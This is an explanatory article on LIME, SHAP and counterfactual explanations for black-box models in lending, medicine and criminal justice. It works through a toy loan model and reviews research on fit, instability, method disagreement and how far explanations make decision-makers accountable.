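# Surrogate-model explanations in credit, healthcare and criminal justice: can they make decisions accountable?

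## Black-box decisions, surrogate explanations and the people involved

Lenders, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient has heart disease, or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow, and companies keep others secret. A surrogate-model explanation is one way to account for such a model's prediction. After the prediction, a separate procedure fits a much simpler model that imitates the original on similar cases, and people read the reasons from the simpler model. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. Defenders say these methods give applicants, doctors and judges more to work with than a number. Critics reply that the simpler model can misrepresent the original, and that the person reading the explanation has no way to tell.

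### From an application to a refusal letter

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo worked through the case of one credit card applicant in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022). They simulated the records of 50,000 current customers, patterned on credit-bureau data, and marked which customers had defaulted within 18 months. Each record held ten *features*, the items of information a model uses, such as the age of the person's oldest credit account, the number of accounts past due and the number of recent inquiries (times a lender looked up the person's credit file). The researchers used these records to fit a *model*, a formula that turns a person's features into a prediction. Their model was a small neural network, and its output, the *score*, was the estimated probability that the person would default.

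The applicant scored 0.294. The bank refuses anyone who scores above a *threshold*, which the researchers had set at 0.25, so it refused this applicant. Nobody has yet given a reason. The network passes ten numbers through three layers of arithmetic, and a loan officer could not learn from its weights why this applicant scored 0.294.

After computing the score, the bank runs a further calculation to find the reason. Its staff first choose a reference profile, an applicant the bank would approve. Nair and colleagues used a very good one, with a predicted default probability of 0.016. The computer then switches the features from the reference values to the applicant's in every possible order and averages how far each switch moves the score. The researchers measured this movement in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, because analysts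 usually fit such models on that scale. They had already merged the ten features into five groups, because several measured nearly the same thing. The applicant's score is −0.876 and the reference score is −4.117, a difference of 3.241. Credit age accounts for 1.925 of it (59 per cent), inquiries for 1.173 (36 per cent), balances for about 4 per cent and heavy use of existing credit for less than 1 per cent. Late payments contribute nothing, since the applicant had none.

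The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample letters for lenders to copy in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. In the letter for scored applications, the lender tells the applicant that the application did not score enough points and lists reasons such as "Insufficient credit experience" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". Those two reasons would be about right for this applicant. The bank does not disclose the percentages, the threshold or the reference profile used in the calculation. A lender also need not explain how a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short. But it may not give a reason that is only close to the real one. A lender that looks only at references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

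The bank made choices in producing this breakdown that the applicant never sees. The cut-off of 0.25 is about −1.10 on the log-odds scale, and this applicant missed it by only 0.22, about 7 per cent of the gap that the calculation divides up. The breakdown therefore mostly explains the distance between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. A different comparison can change the main reason, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious late payment who was using 53 per cent of the available credit. The main reason was the late payment when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed, but it became the use of credit when the comparison was with those who had passed with similar late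 payments.

Nair and colleagues point out that a person guided by the model often makes the final decision, in which case the calculation explains the score but not whatever the loan officer added.

### Surrogates, attributions and counterfactuals

The Wells Fargo network is a *black-box model*, a prediction model too complex or too secret for the people concerned to follow. The breakdown of its score is a *post-hoc explanation*, because the bank produces it after the prediction, by a separate procedure, instead of reading it off the model. A short scorecard that assigns points to each answer needs no such procedure, because anyone can check the sum. The breakdown is also *local*, since it explains one prediction. A *global* explanation describes how a model behaves across everybody it scores, and it can differ considerably from a local one. For example, late payments are among the network's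 important inputs overall, but they had no part in this refusal.

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a black-box model's behaviour around one person's case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to fit such a surrogate to any model, using only the model's outputs for altered versions of the case. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what doctors know about flu. The surrogate only has to be accurate for cases close to the patient's and may fail elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that if the black-box model is highly irregular even close to the case, there may be no simple explanation that is faithful to it.

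SHAP produces a *feature attribution*, a list of numbers meant to measure how much each input pushed one prediction up or down. It uses a rule from game theory to divide the gap between that prediction and an average prediction among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) offers several algorithms for calculating the numbers. One of them, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs, so it uses a surrogate. Others use the structure of a particular type of model and don't fit anything. Lundberg and Lee call any explanation of a prediction an "explanation model", though, and by that broad definition every SHAP result is a surrogate, however it is computed. The Wells Fargo calculation is closely related to SHAP but uses one approved profile in place of the average. Nair and colleagues considered LIME unsuitable for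 this purpose when the refused applicant and the approved one are far apart, because its linear approximation may not fit over such a distance.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the decision to come out the other way. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the well-known example of a lender that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. Producing such an explanation requires only a search for the smallest change that flips the outcome, without imitating the model or dividing a score among its inputs. The explanation can be exactly true of the model and still reveal little about it, since several other changes might have flipped the same decision.

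### Accountability as a relation

A lender can produce any of these explanations without becoming accountable to anyone. Much of this literature borrows its definition of accountability from Bovens's 2007 study of European Union institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being whoever is entitled to an account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough for Bovens, because it does not guarantee that anyone in particular will examine it. The consequences can come from outside the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot force an agency to act, but a parliament that takes up the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on the minister.

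*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition to machine learning and leaves four things to be specified: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party is most naturally the *decision-maker*, meaning the lender, hospital, court or agency that acts on the model's output. In practice, it can be hard to establish who is accountable. Among the persistent obstacles the paper identifies are the habit of blaming the computer and the problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed to an outcome that each can point to another. A refused credit applicant may face both. A credit bureau supplied the data, an outside firm may have built the model or the explanation software, and the lender made the decision.

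The refusal letter begins to meet Bovens's standard, because it tells the applicant something about the lender's conduct. The sample letter also gives an address for questions, a reminder that the applicant may dispute errors in the credit file with the bureau, and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance with the law against credit discrimination. It adds that the bureau had no part in the decision and cannot give reasons for it. So the applicant can write to the lender, but the power to make the lender answer lies mostly with the agency or a court. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) allows for this in its version of Bovens's scheme, which adds the public to the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm.

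### Four uses of an explanation

Wachter and colleagues considered explanations from the perspective of the affected person, who may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before trying again. A fourth use is outside supervision by regulators, journalists and advocacy groups, all of whom Cooper and colleagues include in the forum.

The Wells Fargo breakdown helps an applicant understand the decision reasonably well by showing that a short credit history counted most. It is less useful to someone who wants a different outcome next time, because lengthening a credit history takes time. Inquiries are more promising, since the model counts only those from the past 12 or 24 months. An applicant who looks for such steps, known as *recourse*, accepts the present decision as correct. One who contests the decision assumes it was wrong and needs enough detail to find the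 mistake, whether a false entry in the file or an unlawful ground. A supervisor needs to compare many decisions and will learn little from one letter. US legislators also saw explanations as a deterrent, expecting that lenders who had to give reasons would be less inclined to discriminate, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

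Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a case in which these uses conflict. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. Late payments independently add 3, and inquiries add 2.5. A calculation like the Wells Fargo one splits the joint effect evenly, 2 to each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons will list late payments and inquiries. This is a defensible way to divide up the score. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the listed items. If that figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the letter.

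### Who receives the explanation

The three settings also differ in who gets to see an explanation at all.

| Setting | Typical prediction | Decision-maker | Who receives the explanation | Position of the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Default on a loan | Lender | The applicant | Reads a short list of reasons, without the calculation behind it |
| Medicine | A diagnosis or a future illness | Hospital, through its clinicians | Usually the clinician | Depends on what the clinician passes on |
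| Criminal justice | A new arrest or a missed court date | Court or agency | The judge, and perhaps the defendant | May have to answer a score without seeing how it arose |

An explanation that satisfies a clinician has therefore not yet reached the patient, who bears the consequences. Recipients also differ in what they can understand. An article on the OECD's AI site, *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, warns that an explanation clear to a data scientist may confuse a judge.

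Different recipients are prone to misread explanations in different ways. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a bank refuses a 32-year-old a loan and advises the applicant to raise an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The applicant saves for two years and assumes that the advice still holds at 34, but it may not, because age is one of the model's features. In the second, a doctor sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient. Older patients have higher values, so the doctor infers that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at 53. The paper shows that this inference fails for one model, in which the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls. The doctor can also consider other evidence about the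 patient, whereas the applicant has only what the bank has sent.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model computes for the case at hand, regardless of whether it sounds right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME then showed that it was relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The absurdity of this explanation revealed a fault in the training data that the high accuracy had hidden. A list of theological terms would have been more convincing, but it would not have revealed the fault.

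Shanklin and colleagues note that, without a requirement of faithfulness, a lender could turn someone down because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and give an innocuous reason in the refusal letter. "Number of recent inquiries" is believable to almost anyone who has been shopping around for credit, and the applicant cannot check whether it affected the decision.

Language models can easily produce plausible wording. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives a language model the three largest SHAP values, the predicted probability and the threshold, and prompts it to write a narrative tailored to the person. The prompt also includes the person's protected attributes, with a note that the prediction did not use them. The reader of the narrative is two steps away from the original model, since SHAP condenses the prediction and the language model then rewrites the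 result. If two people with identical figures receive different accounts, the difference comes from the language model's rewriting.

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model, not the world. The 1.925 that the Wells Fargo calculation assigns to credit age describes how one network arrived at one score relative to one reference profile. It does not show whether a short credit history makes people default. An entirely faithful explanation could also show that the model used a factor no lender should rely on.

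## How a surrogate explains one refused loan

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. Without a guarantor, it approves only people who pass both an income test and a debt test. The lender refuses a loan to an applicant who has no guarantor and fails both tests. Nobody needs a surrogate for a rule this short, but here anyone can compare each explanation of the refusal with the whole model, which they could not do with a neural network.

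### LIME

To explain the refusal with LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, the lender's software makes altered copies of the applicant, changing some features and keeping others, and runs the model on each copy. It gives every copy a weight, larger for copies that resemble the applicant, and fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

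ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The applicant is x, the lender's model is f and the explanation is ξ(x). G is a family of simple models, usually linear, and g is any model in G. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ describes that copy in ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever it still matches x. The bracket is the surrogate's error on one copy. The formula squares each error, multiplies it by the copy's weight πₓ(z) and sums the results. Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g.

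Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the applicant and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. When σ is small, only copies close to the applicant carry much weight. The penalty Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K features and infinite for one with more, so K is a hard limit. Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so the software picks K of them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the surrogate's coefficients by least squares.

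A credit file holds numbers instead of words or patches of an image, so the software needs a rule for when a copy matches the applicant on a feature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default rule. The software divides each feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data, and a copy matches the applicant on income if both incomes fall in the same range. It makes 5,000 copies and draws each feature separately, even when features are correlated in the data. The model may therefore have to score people who could not exist, such as someone with no credit cards and a large card balance. Two applicants who fall in the same range on every feature also get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them different scores.

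The guarantor model has three yes-or-no features, so there are only eight possible cases and sampling is unnecessary. The surrogate here uses all eight with equal weight and codes a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The model approves all four cases with a guarantor and one of the four without, so the guarantor's coefficient is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It approves three of the four cases that pass the income test and two of the four that fail it, so income's coefficient is 0.25. Debt's is also 0.25. LIME's own coding, where 1 means "same as the applicant", reverses the signs, so having no guarantor counts −0.75.

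This surrogate correctly gives the applicant 0. It gives 0.5 to someone who passes both tests but has no guarantor, although the model approves that person outright, and an impossible 1.25 to someone who passes both and has a guarantor. A weighted sum cannot represent two tests that help only in combination.

The coefficients also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. If every changed feature halves a case's weight, they become 0.89 for the guarantor and 0.22 for each test. If every change cuts the weight to a tenth, they are 0.99 and 0.08. As the neighbourhood narrows further, they tend to 1, 0 and 0, because only the cases one change away from the applicant still count, and only changing the guarantor alters the outcome in those cases. The narrow surrogate correctly predicts the effect of changing any one feature, but it leaves out the second route to a loan. Garreau and von Luxburg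 found a model for which a coefficient changed sign as the width varied, so the same feature appeared to raise the prediction at one width and lower it at another.

### SHAP

LIME describes how the model's output changes around the applicant, while SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides up the gap to an average output. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published its rule in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. The features are the players, and a *value function*, v(S), gives the proceeds of any group S of them. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known:

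v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

A model usually cannot run with some of its inputs missing. The software therefore keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, takes the other values from members of the reference population, and averages the model's outputs. Suppose half of that population has a guarantor, half passes the income test and half passes the debt test, and that the three are independent. The average approval rates are then as follows.

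| Features held at the applicant's values | Average approval, v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Guarantor | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.5 |
| Guarantor and income | 0 |
| Guarantor and debt | 0 |
| Income and debt | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 |

The first figure is the approval rate for the whole population, in which half have a guarantor and a quarter of the other half pass both tests. The second is lower because people without a guarantor must pass both.

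The attribution for feature i is its Shapley value,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the average when feature i joins the group. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, it is ⅓ when i enters first, ⅙ when it follows one particular feature, and ⅓ when it enters last. For the missing guarantor the arithmetic is

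φ = ⅓(0.25 − 0.625) + ⅙(0 − 0.5) + ⅙(0 − 0.5) + ⅓(0 − 0.5)
= −0.125 − 0.083 − 0.083 − 0.167 = −0.458.

Failing the income test lowers the average only when income enters first or straight after the guarantor, and its value is −0.083. Debt has the same value. Starting from the average of 0.625 and adding the three values gives 0, the model's output for this applicant. This is the sum-to-the-prediction property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

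f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, with φ₀ = v(∅), the average output.

If the reference population changes so that 90 per cent pass the income test, 90 per cent pass the debt test and only 2 per cent have a guarantor, the same formula gives −0.015 for the guarantor and −0.400 for each test. The values again add up to the gap, which is now −0.814.

The reversal is easier to follow if each SHAP value is seen as an average of one-to-one comparisons between the applicant and every member of the reference population. In a comparison with someone who got a loan by passing both tests without a guarantor, the lack of a guarantor contributes nothing, since neither person has one, and each failed test contributes −0.5. Such people make up an eighth of the first population and 79 per cent of the second.

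### What an unknown feature means

The calculation so far has filled in missing features without regard to the known ones. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call this version *interventional* and describe it as widely used. Lundberg and Lee's definition is *conditional*, meaning it averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. They assumed independence between features to simplify the computation. The two versions agree when the features are independent, as they were in both populations above, but features in credit data rarely are.

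Suppose that half the population passes each test and half has a guarantor, as in the first population, but that people tend to find a guarantor when their income is too low. Nine in ten of those who fail the income test have one, against one in ten of those who pass. The interventional calculation gives the failed income test −0.117, but the conditional calculation gives it +0.05, slightly in the applicant's favour. This odd result follows from the definition. An applicant known only to have failed the income test probably has a guarantor, so the expected chance of approval rises from 0.725 to 0.9.

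Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature receives an attribution of zero. Consistency means that a feature's attribution cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Writers often cite this theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP, but it applies only after someone has chosen the value function v. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that multiple Shapley values are still possible despite the uniqueness result, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) says that the model, the case and the value function must be fixed before there is a single answer.

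### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, the version that does fit a surrogate, arrives at the same numbers. Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's regression and replaced its weights, so that the software chooses φ₀ to φ_M to minimise

Σ π(z′) · (v(z′) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢz′ᵢ)²,

with π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)].

In this version, z′ marks the features held at the applicant's values, k is the number of those features, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of M. The complexity penalty is zero. When k is 0 or M, the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the average output and the applicant's output exactly. In the guarantor example, the other six combinations each have a weight of ⅓, and the regression returns −0.458, −0.083 and −0.083 for the first population. The match is exact only when k is 0 or M. With the guarantor alone held at the applicant's value, the surrogate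 gives 0.167, while the true average is 0.25.

With more features, the weights become very uneven. For ten features, a combination that holds one or nine of them fixed gets a weight of 0.1, while one that holds five fixed gets about 0.0014. LIME's weights only decrease as copies get further from the applicant. Lundberg and Lee note that with LIME's usual settings, the regression does not recover Shapley values. They also acknowledge a parallel result in econometrics. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits the regression theorem to Charnes and colleagues, who proved it in 1988.

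The regression is exact only if it covers every combination. Ten features have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample. By default, the SHAP software evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice for each feature, or 2,108 times for thirty features, and larger samples make the estimates less variable, according to its documentation. If the model consists of decision trees, a lender can avoid this sampling with TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). TreeSHAP also has two versions with different value functions, and their results differ when features are correlated.

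### One refusal and several main reasons

The counterfactual explanation of the same refusal is that the applicant would have got the loan with a guarantor, or by passing both tests, but not by passing only one. If every change counts equally, the guarantor is the nearest solution, since it takes one change instead of two. If the lender measures distance by difficulty, passing both tests might be nearer for someone who narrowly failed them and knew nobody willing to act as guarantor. Software may not find the nearest change, so Günther, Szabados and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest cases with a different outcome, from weak ones, which are any cases with a different outcome.

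The table sets these answers side by side, using LIME's signs for the surrogates.

| Explanation | No guarantor | Failed income test | Failed debt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate, all eight cases weighted equally | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Linear surrogate, neighbourhood narrowed to the limit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, half the population passes each test | −0.458 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| SHAP, 90 per cent pass each financial test, 2 per cent have a guarantor | −0.015 | −0.400 | −0.400 |
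| Counterfactual | Changing this is enough | Enough only together with debt | Enough only together with income |

The main reason for the refusal changes from the missing guarantor to the two failed tests, although the model and the applicant stay the same. No row contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit for the output when the reference is (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0). They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

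Whoever computes the explanation for a lender has at least these choices to make:

- The method. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, report that SHAP is widely used in credit risk and that LIME has appeared in prototypes.
- The neighbourhood, if the method is LIME. This includes the width σ and the ranges into which the software cuts each feature.
- The reference population, if the method is SHAP, and the way of filling in unknown features.
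- The number of features shown.
- The output to explain. A bank can use one model both to estimate a probability of default and to accept or reject, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that the Shapley values for the two can disagree.
- The grouping of features, such as whether income and debt count as one item or two.

The number of features shown can change what the applicant learns. With the second population, income and debt tie, so a lender with room for only one reason has to choose between them. A letter that named only income would report the attribution accurately, but an applicant who then passed the income test and reapplied would be refused again.

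The invented model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because its output depends entirely on a combination of features. If a model just adds up its weighted inputs, SHAP gives each input a score equal to its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients for such a model are proportional to the model's own. But the proportion depends on the ranges LIME uses, and in one of their experiments, switching from four ranges to five brought every LIME coefficient close to zero.

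Explanations of a credit model's prediction also change with the group the borrower is compared with. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, trained a model on ten features from a public credit dataset and explained its prediction for one borrower three times. Monthly income was the most important feature when they compared the borrower with all applicants or with those who had repaid. Serious late payments and the use of revolving credit were the most important when they compared the borrower with those who had defaulted.

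Sudjianto and Burakov used a simulation of refused applicants to measure how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason for refusal. They compared each applicant first with a broad sample of people who had just passed, and then with only those among them whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The main reason changed for 32 per cent of refusals. The applicant whose main reason moved from late payment to credit use was an extreme case, which they had picked for the size of the shift. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulated data, the main reason changed for about 7 per cent of refusals. In that simulation, the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

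One response is to treat the reference population as part of the question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the population to fit the comparison the recipient has in mind, and Woźnica and colleagues argue for the same. On this view, the two SHAP rows in the table are correct answers to different questions. The advice still rules out some comparisons, because a person who wants to know why others got a loan learns little from being compared with people who were also refused.

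However, it does not settle the guarantor case. The missing guarantor accounts for the whole refusal if the comparison is with an approved applicant who had only a guarantor, and for none of it if the comparison is with one who had only the two passes. Both comparisons are fair. The lender decides how many of each kind of applicant to include, so it can choose a mixture that produces whichever reason it prefers to give.

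## How far a surrogate can depart from the model it explains

Even after a lender has chosen a method, a reference population and how many reasons to give, its explanation can mislead an applicant. The surrogate may fit the model badly around that applicant. The reasons may change when the lender reruns the software, or when one figure in the file changes slightly. A different method may produce different reasons. And the applicant may draw a conclusion that the explanation does not support, even if every number in it is correct. Researchers measure these failures in different ways, and an explanation that avoids one may still have another.

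| Failure | What researchers compare | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | The surrogate's outputs and the model's, on cases close to the person's | Size of the error, or share of matching decisions |
| Instability | Explanations of one case from repeated runs, or of near-identical cases | Overlap between the top features |
| Disagreement | Explanations of one prediction from different methods | Share of top features with the same rank or sign |
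| Misreading | What a reader infers and what the model does when someone tests it | Rate of correct and false conclusions |

### Poor fit

To measure fit, researchers create artificial cases close to the person's own, run the model and the surrogate on them, and compare the outputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses 50,000 such cases and reports the root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap between the two outputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For yes-or-no decisions, *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) counts how often the surrogate and the model give the same answer.

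A surrogate can look much more faithful on one of these measures than on another. The equally weighted surrogate for the guarantor model has an R² of 0.73 and an RMSE of 0.25, yet it matches the model on all eight decisions if an output of 0.5 counts as an approval. A lender could therefore truthfully report 100 per cent agreement even though the surrogate cannot represent the model's rule.

A surrogate that fits well on average can also fit poorly for some people. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) tested LIME on random forests, models that combine many decision trees, using four public datasets, including one on credit card default. How well LIME fitted varied widely from case to case, even with a narrower neighbourhood. An alternative surrogate scored 0.08 to 0.18 higher on AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In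 *Linear Model Trees*, surrogates that branch like a decision tree also fitted better than LIME's weighted sum, though their explanations are harder to reduce to two reasons in a letter.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, as far as they know, LIME software does not test the surrogate on copies held back from the fitting. A surrogate may therefore match a small set of copies closely and do worse on others. A lender could run that test and print the result, but the standard US refusal letter has no place for it, and an applicant reads the same two reasons whether the fit was good or bad.

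### Instability

LIME and Kernel SHAP usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same case can produce different reasons. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), written with credit scoring in mind, checks whether repeated runs select the same features and whether their coefficients agree. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* adds a score that approaches 1 when near-identical cases get similar explanations.

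A high score on either does not establish faithfulness. If the model has a sharp cut-off between two similar applicants, a faithful explanation should also change between them. LIME's default ranges can hide such a cut-off, making the explanations look very stable.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports how often SHAP's top feature changes between runs. The researchers trained a model and, without changing it, used Kernel SHAP to explain its prediction for each person in the test set five times. Each run used a new random sample of 100 reference cases, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. This gives ten pairs of runs to compare per person. The table gives the results for one type of neural network.

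| Dataset | People explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes (patients) | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit (borrowers) | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the software evaluated every combination of the ten features, so the runs differed only in their reference cases. Attributions in that dataset tend to be small, and the researchers suggest that when several are close in size, a slight shift is enough to reorder them. Practically no pair of runs differed enough in the attribution values to exceed the threshold for instability. But the order of the features did change, and a refusal letter gives only that order, without the values.

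The extreme case was a German Credit applicant whom the model rated 94 per cent likely to be a bad risk, so the decision was not borderline. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the status of the current account and credit history. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, and existing credits ranged from second place to eleventh. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features were each in the top three in at least four runs.

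Larger reference samples make explanations more consistent between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49 per cent of pairs of runs with 100 reference cases and in 19 per cent with 1,600. Summarising the whole reference population in 100 typical profiles also makes the runs agree much better, but the explanations can then represent that population less accurately. For a decision tree trained on the same data, the top three features differed from those for the full population in 89 per cent of comparisons when typical profiles were used, against 6 per cent with random samples.

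The researchers recommend running SHAP several times and reporting which features recur. One run for all 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or about ten seconds per borrower, so five runs for one applicant would take under a minute. Applicants normally get the result of one run. If the lender fixes the starting point of the random draws, a second request will produce an identical letter, and the applicant won't learn that another starting point would have produced a different reason.

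### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are on different scales. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

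Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose one method lists, in order, late payments, inquiries and credit age, all counting against the applicant. A second lists late payments, credit age and balances, but with credit age in the applicant's favour. Two of the three features appear in both lists, so *feature agreement* is ⅔. Only late payments has the same position in both, so *rank agreement* is ⅓. It is also the only shared feature with the same sign, so *sign agreement* is ⅓, as is *signed rank agreement*, which requires the same position and sign. The other two measures, *rank correlation* and *pairwise rank agreement*, compare how the methods order features the user chooses.

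They applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use gradients, meaning how fast the model's output changes with each input. The data came from four sources:

- COMPAS, with seven features on 4,937 defendants whom a commercial risk score had rated as high or low risk
- German Credit, with twenty features on 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, a collection of news sentences sorted by topic
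- ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. On the news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. But on the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches.

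Random sampling accounts for little of the disagreement between the lists. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and for COMPAS they computed exact Shapley values.

They then showed pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the gradient methods in only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which need not be the more faithful one. The study's best-known figure, that 86 per cent of practitioners resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or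 did not know how to, comes from the 14 participants who reported meeting disagreements at work. Seven had personal favourites, five had no answer and two suggested measuring fidelity.

Krishna and colleagues suspected that explanation methods disagree because complex models make the true explanation harder to find, and different methods get it wrong in different ways. Han and colleagues offer another explanation, showing that eight popular methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all fit a simple model to the black-box model but differ in where they fit it and how they measure error. The methods can therefore disagree without any of them being wrong.

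This can happen even with a model that only adds up its inputs. Suppose each inquiry lowers an applicant's score by 2 points and each year of credit history raises it by 3, and the applicant has five inquiries and two years of history. A gradient method returns the rates, −2 and 3, so it ranks credit history first. Methods that switch features off by setting them to zero return the totals, −10 and 6, so they rank inquiries first. An applicant who wants to know how much another year of history would add needs the rates, but the totals are more useful for understanding the current score.

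For more complicated models, Han and colleagues prove that no explanation fits well everywhere. Across all possible inputs, a linear surrogate's largest error is at least as large as that of the best possible linear surrogate, which is one third for the guarantor model. So even if a surrogate fits well in one neighbourhood, it is off by at least that much in another that contains the badly predicted input. The result does not apply if the model is itself linear, because one surrogate can then be right everywhere.

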